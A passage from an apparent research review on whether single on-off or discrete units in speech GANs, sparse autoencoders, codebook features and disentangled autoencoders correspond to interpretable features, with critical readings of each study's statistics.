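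The figures also contain a sign that the bits interact, which Beguš doesn't discuss. A regression that treated the eight codes as unrelated categories, and so let the bits interact freely, had an AIC of 2038.5. That is 97 points better than a regression that only added up the bits' separate effects, even after the penalty for extra complexity.

The best candidate for a single-bit feature was the sound *s*. The first bit was on in the codes for *ask*, *greasy* and *suit*, and also in the code for *dark*. About 27% of the *dark* recordings ended in an *s*-like hiss, because the speakers were often reading a sentence with the words "dark suit". In a regression without interactions, all three bits affected whether the output contained such a hiss, and the first had the largest effect. The network also produced words it had never encountered. One was *start*, which it produced from the code for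 *dark*, as if it had added an *s*.

Beguš estimates an 8.6% chance that four such words would share a bit value by accident, since 6 of the 70 ways to choose four codes out of eight have this property. That estimate counts *dark*, which doesn't contain *s*. For the three words that do, the chance is 24 in 56, or 43%. Switching off the first bit didn't reliably remove the sound either. With the first bit off, the two codes with the second bit also off gave *s*-like sounds in 43 and 41 of 100 outputs, while the two with the second bit on gave them in 1 and 0.

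### When a sound takes three bits

In a larger model, the same sound was represented by several bits. Beguš and Zhou (2022), in *Modeling speech recognition and synthesis simultaneously*, trained a nine-bit version on 757,120 recordings of 508 words. They gave 10,914 new recordings to the network that recovers codes and checked which bits were associated with an initial *s*. Three bits were most clearly associated with it. When all three were 0, 47.9% of the words began with *s*, compared with 5.0% when all three were 1.

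A test of how these three bits affect the output used 20 sets of sounds. In each set, the bits moved together from 0 to 3 in small steps while everything else stayed fixed. In 11 of the 20 sets, an initial *s* was present at 0 and then disappeared. In about eight of those, the only major change was in the first consonant. This is good evidence that the three bits jointly control initial *s* in some contexts. But because the bits always moved together, the test cannot show what each one does alone or whether their effects add up.

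The reason Beguš and Zhou offer for using three bits is that about 54 of the 508 words begin with *s*, and fixing three of the nine bits leaves 64 codes, just enough for those words. Fixing only one bit would reserve 256 codes for them and leave only 256 for the other 454 words.

The same arithmetic fits the smaller models. A bit that is on in half of all codes suits a feature that occurs in half of the words. In Beguš's eight-word model, four words had an *s*-like sound if *dark* is included, and one bit was enough to separate them. Beguš and Zhou trained another three-bit model on a slightly different set of eight words, about half of which had an *s* or *sh* sound. One bit again had by far the largest regression coefficient in magnitude, at −2.5 compared with −0.5 and 0.2 for the others. When a code has barely enough patterns for all the words, rare features have to share bits, however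 well the training works.

Chen and Elsner looked directly for joint effects of units in ciwGAN, a related design whose word code allows only one active unit at a time. They trained it on English and French syllables. French uses nasal vowels to distinguish words, while in English a vowel becomes nasal only before a nasal consonant. They used regressions to find the units most closely related to nasality, then varied pairs of them over a grid from −5 to 5. These units were continuous, so the results apply to on-off codes only by analogy.

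In the English model, one unit mainly controlled nasal consonants, and nasal vowels appeared along with them. The French model had a separate pair of units for nasal vowels, which tended to appear when one unit was positive and the other negative. After the researchers balanced the syllable types in the English data, joint effects appeared there too. How often each syllable type occurs can therefore affect whether a feature depends on one unit or several. A detector made a yes-no decision about each sound, so some of these joint effects could come from a threshold on an additive score, as in the majority-vote example.

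Chen and Elsner conclude that their results qualify Beguš's earlier claim that single units correspond to phonological features, because only the natural English data fitted it. Barman, Mahanta and Sharma (2024) read the paper more generously in *Deciphering Assamese Vowel Harmony with Featural InfoWaveGAN*, citing it as confirmation that the units correspond to identifiable features.

Barman and colleagues used fiwGAN to study vowel harmony in Assamese, a language of north-eastern India in which *i* or *u* changes the vowels before it. They trained a seven-bit model on 4,789 recordings of 82 words. It produced new words that followed the rule, such as *debeku*, and others in which only the nearest vowel changed. This suggests the network learned something about harmony. However, the researchers' statistics cover the vowels in the generated words, and they report no test of what any bit does.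 They describe each bit as corresponding to a distinct feature, but this is how Beguš intended the design to work rather than a finding of their study.

### Shared vowels inside separate word units

Features can also be spread out inside a network whose code is local by design. Šegedin and Beguš (2025), in *Exploring the Encoding of Linguistic Representations in the Fully-Connected Layer*, trained ciwGAN on nine words, with one unit for each. As in the Slavic network, the first layer multiplies each unit's value by a fixed set of weights and adds the results. Each unit's weights form a grid whose 16 columns correspond to successive stretches of time. When the rest of the network received only one word unit's grid, it produced that word.

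They then cut out the columns that produced only a vowel. Columns for high vowels, such as the *i* sounds in *greasy*, tended to resemble each other across different words and to differ from those for low vowels. The network had therefore reused vowel patterns across words, even though each word had its own unit and nothing in the code required the reuse. No code unit in this model stands for "high vowel", so someone examining only the code would miss the feature.

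However, the patterns don't act independently. A column that produced a plain vowel by itself produced an *s* followed by a vowel when three copies were placed side by side. The same happened in all eight arrangements of vowel columns from *suit* and *greasy*. Some parts of these columns produced only the hiss and others only the vowel, so a column evidently also holds information about neighbouring sounds. The first layer is additive, and the context effects arise in later layers.

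### Voicing as a direction

The clearest evidence that speech models store linguistic features in an orderly way comes from work published in 2026 on much larger networks with continuous units. These models learn from unlabelled speech. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, tested whether they represent sounds as sums of features. The sounds *d* and *t* differ in voicing, and so do *b* and *p*. If voicing always adds the same thing, then

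*b* = *p* + (*d* − *t*)

where each letter is the model's list of internal values for that sound. Rearranged, this is *b* − *d* − *p* + *t* = 0. That is the formula for an interaction of zero, with voicing and use of the lips as the two features.

Choi and colleagues checked 19 features in English and 95 other languages. They counted an example as a success if the calculated sound was closer to real examples of *b* than other sounds were, though not as close as two examples of *b* are to each other. For English, the best layers of three models succeeded in 94%, 92% and 61% of cases, compared with at most 19% for standard acoustic measurements. Although all three models had learned only from English, one still reached 93% on the other languages, while the other two fell to 45% and 39%. The test is fairly lenient, because a small interaction could remain in a case that counts as a success.

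The directions can also be used to change speech sounds. Choi and colleagues calculated each feature's direction as a difference between averages and added multiples of it to the model's values for a single sound. A separate network then turned the edited values back into audio. For all eight features tested this way, the acoustic measurements changed as phonetics predicts. One edit made an English *i* sound as if it were spoken with rounded lips, although English has no such vowel. An edit sometimes changed more than one property of the audio. For example, making a *b* more hiss-like also removed the burst of air that marks it as a *b*.

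A model also has to keep one sound's features separate from those of neighbouring sounds. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) reports that the voicing direction for the current sound is roughly at right angles to the one for the previous sound. The model can therefore represent both separately at a single moment of the recording. *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* uses the middle of each sound because the arithmetic works more reliably there than on an average over the whole sound.

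These results favour additive spread rather than interactions, at least in the models' internal values. They don't identify a single unit for voicing, and they suggest that voicing is a matter of degree. As Choi and colleagues added more of the voicing direction to a *b*, the vocal-fold vibration began progressively earlier, until it extended into the silence before the lips open. A single on-off unit could separate *b* from *p*, but other units would have to represent the intermediate degrees of voicing.

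## Binary codes for the activations of language models

In language models, too, what a unit represents can depend on how strongly it fires. A unit in an ordinary sparse autoencoder has a strength as well as an on-off state. People usually label the unit by reading the passages where it is strongest, so the label may not hold at lower strengths. Quirke and colleagues describe a unit that fires inside the documentation of Python programs over the top 70% of its range. At lower strengths, it also fires in many kinds of text unrelated to programming.

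Explanations of features generally become less accurate as activation strength falls. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* reports this decline after testing explanations on passages from ten bands of activation strength, and finds that it is slower in transcoders than in sparse autoencoders. Exact activation strengths can also hide information, as they can in other continuous units.

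Setting every active unit to 1 removes both problems, but its effect on performance depends on the task. Asghari and colleagues found that their classifiers performed almost as well with this change. In regression, where the network has to predict a quantity, binarising a top-*k* layer lowered the share of variation explained by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the drop was significant at every width.

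Researchers still train sparse autoencoders whose units take graded values. For example, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a large collection for the Qwen3 language models. Each unit has an on-off gate that multiplies a graded value.

### Codebook features

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) builds on-off units into the language model itself. At chosen points in the network, it replaces each activation with the sum of *k* vectors from a learned library, usually of 10,000 vectors. The network picks the *k* vectors closest in direction to the original activation and adds them at full strength, so each vector is either in the sum or out of it, like an on-off unit. Choosing 8 vectors from 10,000 conveys at most 91 bits, whereas a list of 1,024 16-bit numbers can hold 16,384 bits.

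The first test used artificial sequences with known features. A simple machine moved at random among 100 numbered states, with ten possible moves from each, and a small network learned to predict the digits of the state numbers. After training, some units fired for particular states. When one of these units was on, the machine was in the matching state 97.1% of the time on average. For the best single neuron that detected the same share of a state's occurrences, the figure was 70.5%. Replacing the active units in the feedforward layers (the parts that process each token separately) with those for another state moved the network's predictions most of the way to that state's. Replacing them in only one layer had a much smaller effect, so several layers held copies of the information.

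Tamkin and colleagues analyzed these units in a network limited to one vector at each point. Only 63.7% of the moves this network generated were valid, compared with 96.8% for the original. Allowing 128 vectors raised the figure to 95.8%.

Performance dropped less in real language models. In a model with 410 million parameters, placing 8 active vectors in each attention head (a part that moves information between tokens) lowered next-token accuracy from 50.5% to 46.7%, about the same as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. With 64 active vectors, accuracy was 48.4%. These figures depend on training the whole model to work with the vectors. When the researchers froze the model and trained only the vectors, accuracy fell to 31.2%. The units therefore describe a modified language model and may not match anything in the original.

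Many units responded to recognisable subjects, such as months of the year or names beginning with *B*, but the exact tokens they fired on could be odd. One unit for fighting fired on the word *the* but not on *quarrel* next to it, possibly because the model stores information about a word at neighbouring positions. Tamkin and colleagues also compared units with neurons on simple text patterns, and the units' precision was on average more than 30 percentage points higher. However, they had chosen units that already looked simple, so the result doesn't show how easy a typical unit is to interpret.

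To steer the model, they looked for units that were on for more than half the tokens in some passage and seemed to track its topic. They then switched these units on while the model wrote. The table gives the percentage of outputs that mentioned the topic:

| Topic | Unsteered | One topic vector added per head | Every vector in the head replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
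| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

The topic often appeared only many words later, where it fitted naturally. This is good evidence that the units influence what the model writes, but not that a single unit acts as a switch for a topic, because even the milder intervention turned on 12 to 18 units across the network. The stronger one filled all eight places in a head with copies of the same vector, which amounts to giving one unit a strength of 8, something an on-off code never does in normal use.

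The units also fired at very uneven rates. In a one-layer model of children's stories, a few fired extremely often and many hardly fired at all.

### Keep the top *k*, then set them to 1

Quirke and colleagues left the language model unchanged and attached the on-off units to it afterwards. Their method adds one step to an ordinary top-*k* sparse autoencoder or transcoder:

output = *W*₂ × binarise(top-*k*(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)) + *b*₂

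After the usual top-*k* step, a new step replaces every remaining positive value with 1. Training uses a straight-through estimator with the slope of a sigmoid.

Most of their experiments used skip-transcoders, which are transcoders for feedforward layers with an extra linear connection directly from input to output. This connection complicates the idea of a binary code because it can still carry graded information, so the on-off units only have to supply the part of the output that the connection cannot.

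The researchers trained these coders on SmolLM2, a family of small language models, mostly with 10 billion tokens of text. For the version with 135 million parameters, they tried several values of *k* and three random starts. When they used Adam, a standard optimiser, nearly all the units in the binary autoencoders fell out of use, so they switched to another optimiser.

In the small model, on-off units matched or beat graded ones on unweighted average fuzzing scores but often scored lower when the averages were weighted by firing rate. When Quirke and colleagues replaced the layer's real output with the coder's, the model's predictions got worse with both kinds of coder, but the loss increased more with on-off units.

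Binarising removes weak activations, but it doesn't make a unit fire every time its feature is present. For example, the unit for searching described earlier missed a "Search" in a list of book titles. The top-*k* limit may be partly responsible, since a unit stays off whenever *k* others have larger pre-activations, even if its feature is present.

Sparse probing gave the on-off units their best results in the small model. The table shows scores for four of its layers, including a version trained with Gumbel-softmax and versions that had extra training to preserve the language model's predictions:

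| Layer | Graded | On-off | On-off, Gumbel-softmax | Graded, extra training | On-off, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

Quirke and colleagues' figures show that the plain on-off units did worse at layer 0 and better at the other three layers, both before and after the extra training, which changed little. This doesn't fit their statement that the on-off units did worse before the extra training and better after it. Some of the differences are also within the variation between random starts.

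Training the Gumbel-softmax version through the top-*k* step was unstable, so the researchers instead divided its units into *k* groups and turned on the unit with the largest value in each.

### Units that fire on most tokens

The weighted scores were lower because the on-off units that fired most often tended to have low interpretability scores. In layer 9 of the small model, the most frequent on-off unit fired on over half of all tokens, while no graded unit fired on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues show a frequent on-off unit that fires on more than half the tokens in passages about loans, weight loss, cyclones and the US Capitol, with no visible pattern.

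They suggest that training moves the information from weak activations into these frequent units. A graded unit can be slightly on for many tokens, but an on-off unit is either fully on or off, so the coder may use separate units for the small corrections. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it directly. One test would be whether the frequent on-off units can predict the weak activations in a graded coder trained on the same layer.

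Training might favour units that are on often because they can explain more of the variation in activations. Suppose activations vary along one direction in a bell curve, and a single on-off unit has to reproduce as much of that variation as possible. A unit that is on for the top 1% of values can explain 7% of the variation, one that is on for the top 10% can explain 34%, and one that is on for the top 50% can explain 64%, which is the maximum. Training for reconstruction alone therefore pushes the unit towards being on half the time, whether or not "above average in this direction" means anything to a person.

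That can't fully explain the difference in layer 9, because both coders had a linear shortcut that could carry such a direction. It applies more directly to binary autoencoders, which have no shortcut.

Graded units can also fire often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied units that fire on more than 10% of tokens in ordinary sparse autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B. Many of these units came in pairs with opposite directions, one covering the positive half of a line and the other the negative half.

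To test whether the frequent units were an accident of training, the researchers removed the directions those units covered from the activations and trained a new autoencoder. Far fewer frequent units appeared. When the researchers instead removed the directions of the same number of rarer units, the frequent ones came back. This suggests that frequent units reflect something in the language model, so a high firing rate isn't necessarily a fault. The result doesn't explain why binarising would produce more of them.

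Even some units that fire often have simple labels. One fired on 16% of tokens and changed the probability of words beginning with *R*. Of the 100 tokens it affected most, 98 began with that letter. Others tracked the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph. A judge that sees only short passages could easily miss such a pattern, so some frequent units may be more interpretable than their low scores suggest.

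Other frequent units seem to change meaning with the context. One pair of opposite units separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model with eleven such pairs and asked a language model judge which side of the pair each continuation resembled. The judge answered "unclear" for 2–5% of continuations when it saw examples from the same passage, and for 53–80% when the examples came from other passages. These units affect the output reliably within a passage, but nobody could give them one label for all passages.

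### Whether polysemanticity is ineliminable

Quirke and colleagues draw a broad conclusion from the frequent units. When they tried to remove one source of polysemanticity, weak activations, the polysemanticity reappeared in another form. They therefore "suspect but cannot prove" that it can't be eliminated from neural activations. If they are right, a network's activity can't be completely broken down into readable parts. They connect this to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued for decades that minds are holistic rather than built from logical atoms. They advise against using binary coders for most purposes.

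Their own appendix contains a result that is hard to square with that advice. In the larger SmolLM2 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, on-off units scored better on every measure:

| F1 score | On-off | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, plain average | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by firing rate | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, plain average | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection, weighted by firing rate | 0.702 | 0.670 |

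Weighting still lowered the on-off scores, by 0.08 for fuzzing and 0.14 for detection, so the frequent units were again less readable than the rest, but they no longer cancelled the on-off units' advantage. This shows that the trade-off in the small model doesn't hold in every model. The result comes from a single random start, with scores averaged over four layers, and the gap in weighted detection is small, so it doesn't show that on-off units improve as models grow.

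The experiment also tested only one way of training on-off units. It did not penalise units for firing too often, and top-*k* limits only the number of active units per token. *ISBC* (Iacus and Qi, 2026) shows how much such a penalty can matter. It compressed a fixed language model's vectors for 127,600 news items into 16 on-off units per item. The training aimed for six active units per item, and a separate balance penalty pushed every unit towards the same firing rate of 6/16.

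With the balance penalty, each unit was on for 34% to 40% of news items. Without it, six units were always on and the other ten always off in all three training runs. This met the target of six active units exactly, but gave every news item the same code. The training objective can therefore produce always-on units even when the activations contain plenty of information to encode.

Iacus and Qi also found a good example of one unit marking one difference. They looked for common codes that differed in a single unit and picked the pair with the most items. Both groups were almost entirely sports news:

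| | Unit off | Unit on |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,050 | 1,224 |
| Mention a touchdown or quarterback | 1.6% | 45.8% |
| Mention a home run or inning | 23.9% | 1.5% |

With the other 15 units fixed, this unit separated American football from baseball and other sports. Both codes occur in real data, so the comparison avoids the problem of unfamiliar codes that flip tests have, but it covers only one setting of the other units. The unit is on for more than a third of all news, most of which isn't about American football, so it must mean something else when the other units are set differently.

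That is a drawback of the balance penalty itself, because a unit that has to fire on over a third of inputs can't stand for a rare feature. The penalty also doesn't refute Quirke and colleagues' claim about where unreadable information goes, since the information might move somewhere else if a penalty removed the frequent units. Quirke and colleagues note that other researchers tried penalising frequent units in sparse autoencoders and didn't find it especially promising.

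They suggest mixing on-off and graded units, since some concepts are yes-or-no and others are matters of degree. That seems sensible, and it would allow the narrower claim that some apparent polysemanticity may just result from forcing a graded quantity into an on-off unit.

### A penalty on firing rates

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, set out to eliminate both frequent and dead units. Their encoder has no top-*k* limit. A unit is on if its pre-activation is zero or more, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active units. Two penalties, computed over batches of 512 activations, discourage the network from using units carelessly:

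entropy penalty = −α Σ *r*ᵢ log₂ *r*ᵢ

covariance penalty = β Σ |cov(*i*, *j*)|, over all pairs of different units

Here *r*ᵢ is the share of the batch for which unit *i* is on, and α and β set the strength of each penalty. Entropy measures unpredictability in bits, so the first penalty favours units whose state is easy to predict. The second discourages units from switching on and off together.

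The entropy penalty has an odd property. It is zero for a unit that never fires, but it is also zero for one that always fires. The cost of a unit peaks at a firing rate of about 37%:

| Firing rate | Entropy cost, before multiplying by α |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.066 |
| 37% | 0.531 |
| 80% | 0.258 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 |

A unit that fires on 80% of inputs could therefore reduce its penalty by firing more often. The covariance penalty doesn't prevent this, because an always-on unit has no covariance with anything. Such a unit would be useless for reconstruction, since it only adds a constant that the decoder already has.

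Cho and colleagues checked on artificial data that their method could measure entropy correctly. They chose *r* perpendicular directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions. To make each example, they tossed a fair coin for each direction and added the directions whose coins came up heads, so each example contained exactly *r* bits of information. For values of *r* up to 512, the trained network's estimated entropy closely matched *r*. Without the penalties, the estimates were clearly higher.

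In the formula above, a unit that is on half the time contributes only half a bit, because −0.5 × log₂ 0.5 = 0.5. A perfect code with one unit per coin would therefore score *r*/2 instead of *r*. Either the measurements included the off-state term that the formula omits, or the network used more units than it needed.

The test is also easy for on-off units because its data were sums of independent on-off directions. These are the conditions under which an additive decoder can identify single units. The test shows that the training works when such units exist, but not that a language model's activations have this form.

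### Counting interpretable units

For the main comparison, Cho and colleagues trained their autoencoder on activations from two Llama 3.2 models, with four times as many units as the activations had dimensions. They needed some measure of strength to rank the units, so they used how surprising each unit's state was:

log₂ |state − firing rate|

For each token, the ten units with the highest values counted as active. A language model then read a few examples for each unit and named what the tokens had in common. A judge looked at up to eight more tokens and decided whether the name fitted each one. The unit's score was the share of "yes" answers, and any unit with a score above zero counted as interpretable.

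The table compares the on-off autoencoder with an ordinary top-*k* one, using GPT-4.1 as the judge:

| Model and layer | Interpretable units, on-off | Interpretable units, top-*k* | Average score, on-off | Average score, top-*k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 5 | 2,449 | 2,763 | 0.439 | 0.445 |
| 1B, layer 9 | 3,624 | 2,542 | 0.394 | 0.461 |
| 1B, layer 11 | 4,140 | 2,684 | 0.382 | 0.452 |
| 1B, layer 14 | 3,971 | 2,004 | 0.323 | 0.418 |
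| 3B, layer 20 | 6,805 | 2,508 | 0.348 | 0.425 |

The on-off autoencoder had more interpretable units than any of the five alternatives in every layer except layer 5, where the top-*k* version had more. The on-off autoencoder's average score was lower than the top-*k* version's in all five layers.

However, a unit counts as interpretable if the judge says "yes" for even one of its test tokens, which is a very low bar. If the judge wrongly says "yes" one time in ten, a meaningless unit with eight test tokens has a 57% chance of being counted. An autoencoder with more active units would then almost automatically have more that count as interpretable. The judge also saw only tokens for which the unit was active, so the score is closer to precision than to recall. It would not reveal that a unit, such as the one for searching, missed half the instances of its feature.

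Cho and colleagues argue that the lower averages reflect complex features that are hard to put into words. When they kept only the 3,500 best-scoring on-off units in layer 11, the average rose to 0.574, slightly above the best alternative's 0.557. But this comparison isn't fair, because they didn't remove the worst units from the other autoencoders.

In some examples, the judge was at fault. One unit fired on the letters *em* in *trembled* and once in "lem me guess". The explainer proposed "tokens related to trembling or shaking actions", which scored 0, although "the letters *em*" would have been a good label. Other units had clear meanings and high scores. One fired on body parts such as *head*, *arms* and *lips*, and another on verbs of looking.

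A larger number of interpretable units may not mean more features, because several units may stand for the same one. Cho and colleagues suggest that an on-off autoencoder splits a continuous property, such as colour, into several units, and that this may be why the number of units grows in later layers.

### Steering and lost precision

Cho and colleagues tested steering on film-review classification, which language models do more accurately after reading a few solved examples. They averaged the on-off codes for 512 prompts with eight examples and for 512 with none, subtracted one average from the other and kept the 256 largest differences. They used the decoder to turn these differences into a direction, then added it to the model's activations for new reviews without examples. The direction from the on-off autoencoder improved accuracy more than those from the other autoencoders.

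This shows that the on-off code contains information the model can use. But the intervention involves up to 256 units at once, each with a fractional weight, so it gives little evidence about the effect of flipping a single unit. A code that spreads each feature across many units could do equally well.

Rounding to 0 or 1 also loses information. The reconstruction error of Cho and colleagues' method was 25–100% higher than the top-*k* autoencoder's in all five layers, although they see no significant difference between their method and the alternatives. The gap with a lightly penalised ordinary autoencoder was sometimes far larger. In layer 14, for example, the error was 0.04 for their method and 0.00003 for the autoencoder.

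Their remedy is to combine several on-off units into one value before decoding. With *C* units *b*₀, *b*₁ and so on, the value is

(*b*₀ + 2*b*₁ + 4*b*₂ + …) / (2^*C* − 1)

With *C* = 2, the four possible patterns give 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The number of combined values stays the same as *C* grows, so the encoder needs *C* times as many on-off units. In layer 11, the results were:

| On-off units per value | Reconstruction error | Active | Interpretable | Average score |
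|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0110 | 5,464 | 3,882 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.0077 | 4,195 | 2,951 | 0.371 |
| 3 | 0.0070 | 3,023 | 2,170 | 0.391 |
| 4 | 0.0066 | 2,841 | 2,029 | 0.376 |

Adding the second unit produced most of the reduction in error. The number of interpretable values fell by nearly half as the number of units increased from one to four, which fits the idea that single on-off units had been splitting graded features.

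However, this remedy gives up much of the original aim, because Cho and colleagues interpret the combined values rather than the separate units. Four units together can express 16 strengths, and the unit *b*₀ makes only the smallest adjustment. Like the last bit of an ASCII character, it would distinguish odd from even levels and probably mean nothing by itself.

### Why the two studies don't settle the question

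Cho and colleagues report that their autoencoder has no very frequent units, while Quirke and colleagues found one that fired on over half of all tokens. It would be tempting to conclude that the entropy penalty solved the problem, but the studies differ in almost every other way too:

| | Quirke and colleagues | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | SmolLM2, 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters |
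| What the units reproduce | Mainly a feedforward layer's output, with help from a linear shortcut | The activations themselves |
| Width | 64 times the activations in the larger model | 4 times the activations |
| Limit on active units | At most *k* per token | None |
| Penalties on firing | None | Entropy and covariance |
| Training data | Mostly 10 billion tokens | About 6.6 million activations, used 200 times |
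| Interpretability test | Telling active passages or tokens from inactive ones | Whether a name fits further active tokens |

The definition of "active" matters most. Suppose a unit is on for 99% of tokens. Under Cho and colleagues' measure, its state is surprising only when it is off, so it can rank among the ten most surprising units on about 1% of tokens at most. A count based on that measure would make the unit look rare even though it is almost always on. Cho and colleagues attribute the suppression of frequent units partly to the measure. The raw on-off states would show whether the units are in fact rarely on.

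Their other results show how much such choices can affect the numbers. They rescaled an ordinary autoencoder's units to have the same average and spread before ranking them. This didn't change the reconstruction errors, but with GPT-4.1 as the judge, it cut the number of interpretable units in layer 11 from 1,380 to 482 and raised the number in layer 14 from 1,600 to 2,661.

A matched test would train on-off and graded coders on the same layer of the same model, with the same text and width. Each kind should be trained both with and without a penalty on firing rates, because the penalty might help graded units just as much. The penalty should discourage very high rates without forcing every unit to the same rate, as Iacus and Qi's does. Repeating the training from several random starts would show whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

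An on-off coder loses more information than a graded one with the same number of active units, *k*. Researchers would therefore need to compare the coders both at equal *k* and at equal damage to the language model's predictions, even if the on-off coder needs more active units in the second comparison. They should measure firing rates from the raw units and test each unit's explanation on similar passages where the unit stays off. Flipping single units in many different passages would show whether readable units also have consistent effects.

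If Quirke and colleagues' hypothesis is correct and unreadable information always moves elsewhere, removing the frequent units should make something else worse, such as the loss, the number of active units per token or the readability of the remaining units. If nothing else gets worse, the frequent units were probably a side effect of the coder's training.

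## Supervision and design choices that tie features to units

The coders in the previous section had to find features in language models that weren't built to be readable. Single units track features more reliably when researchers can design training around those features, through the network's architecture, its task or labels. But the more researchers guide training this way, the less they can infer about what the network would have learned without guidance.

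### Codes that lie on a grid

Much of the work on readable units uses variational autoencoders. The encoder gives each unit a range of likely values, and the decoder receives a random draw from that range. A penalty keeps the ranges close to a bell curve. This can leave the rotation problem described earlier, in which units for horizontal and vertical position can turn into mixtures of both without increasing the training loss.

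*Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations* (Friede, Reimers and colleagues, 2023) replaced the continuous units with discrete ones. Each of the ten units takes one of 64 categories spaced evenly along a line, so the possible codes form a grid. Rotating the grid by 30 degrees moves its points off the grid. A quarter turn keeps them on it but is harmless, because it only swaps or reverses units.

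They tested this on pictures of a circle that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position, training 50 models of each kind. Even the best continuous codes lay at an angle to the two positions, while more than a quarter of the discrete codes lined up with them.

The grid alone still lets an encoder rearrange the points in any order. Random draws discourage many of these rearrangements, because a draw sometimes lands on a point next to the intended one, and the error is smaller if that point stands for a similar image. The nearest neighbours on a grid differ in only one unit, so this favours units that each change one thing about the image.

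The same reasoning applies to on-off units. Codes A and B for the coloured shapes have the same loss only if every unit always takes its intended state. Suppose each unit is wrong in 1% of draws. In code A, a wrong unit makes one feature wrong, so an object has 0.02 wrong features on average. In code B, a wrong first unit makes both colour and shape wrong, which raises the average to about 0.03. Noise can therefore push training toward the readable code, although this effect weakens as the units' states become less random.

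Friede and colleagues compared discrete and continuous units on six image datasets with known factors, using six measures of how well units match factors. The discrete units did better in 31 of the 36 comparisons. One measure, the mutual information gap, is the share of a factor's information carried by the most informative unit minus the share carried by the second most informative. A score of 100% means that one unit carries all the information about the factor and no other unit carries any.

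On dSprites, a collection of simple shapes, discrete units raised the median score from about 4% to 17.4%. Their medians on the other five collections ranged from 8.5% to 28.8%, so the best unit for a typical factor was still not far ahead of the second-best. Adding a penalty on dependence between units raised the range across all six collections to 14.9% to 42.4%.

The discrete models also let researchers pick a good training run without knowing the factors. Friede and colleagues computed each model's loss with its soft training values and again after rounding them, then chose the models with the smallest difference. This raised the dSprites score from 21.7% to 39.5%, but slightly lowered the scores on two other datasets.

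### Ten allowed values per unit

In *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023) gave each unit its own list of ten learned values. The encoder produces a number for each unit, and the network replaces it with the nearest value on that unit's list. Codebook features, by contrast, select whole vectors from one library. With separate lists, adjusting one value changes every code that uses it, which encourages the decoder to give that value the same meaning in every code.

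The researchers combined these lists with unusually strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They guessed that the simplest map from an organised code to the images would be close to the true one.

Their main measure, modularity, asks how much of a unit's information about the known factors concerns a single factor. It runs from 0, for a unit equally informative about all of them, to 1, for a unit informative about only one:

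| Images | Plain autoencoder | Best continuous alternative | Ten values per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (simple scenes) | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| MPI3D (a real robot arm) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Falcor3D | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D (a robot scene with nine factors) | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

For Isaac3D, a score of 0.78 means that roughly 80% of an average unit's information about the nine factors was about its main factor, compared with 48% for the plain autoencoder. Removing weight decay lowered the average score over the four collections from 0.76 to 0.63. Quantisation also raised the average from 0.50 to 0.63 for a network that, like fiwGAN, learns to recover a code from its own output.

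In a highly modular code, each unit concerns one factor, but a factor can still be spread over several units. Some factors had up to 40 values, too many for one ten-valued unit, so the network used several units for each. On a measure of how few units share each factor, the quantised code averaged 0.50, below the 0.59 of one continuous method.

Hsu and colleagues also varied one unit at a time, holding the others fixed, and decoded the results. Judging the images by eye, they found that each unit in the robot scene usually changed one factor, and sometimes two, in a consistent way. They write that "we do not understand why our method performs as well as it does", and they worry that it suits benchmarks whose factors are themselves discrete.

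A ten-valued unit is also not an on-off unit, though it could be replaced by ten on-off units, one for each value, such as "the wall is red". Each would be readable, but flipping one alone would not make sense, because switching on "red" would require switching off "blue". Numbering the ten values in binary would take only four units, but, as in ASCII, most of the bits would mean nothing by themselves.

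### Strokes in a restricted Boltzmann machine

A restricted Boltzmann machine has a layer of visible units, such as pixels, connected to a layer of hidden units. Instead of having a separate encoder and decoder, it assigns a probability to every combination of visible and hidden states. When the pixels are on or off, the log-odds that pixel *i* is on are

*g*ᵢ + Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*h*ⱼ

where *h*ⱼ is the state of hidden unit *j*, *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight between them and *g*ᵢ is the pixel's own bias. Switching on a hidden unit therefore adds a fixed amount to each pixel's log-odds, whatever the other hidden units are doing. There are no interactions on this scale, although the probabilities themselves don't simply add up.

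Tubiana and Monasson (2016), in *Emergence of Compositional Representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, trained a restricted Boltzmann machine with 400 hidden units on handwritten digits, without labels. Each hidden unit came to affect a small area of the image and looked like a pen stroke. Although the training did not explicitly encourage sparsity, about 240 units were silent and about 20 were strongly active in a typical generated digit.

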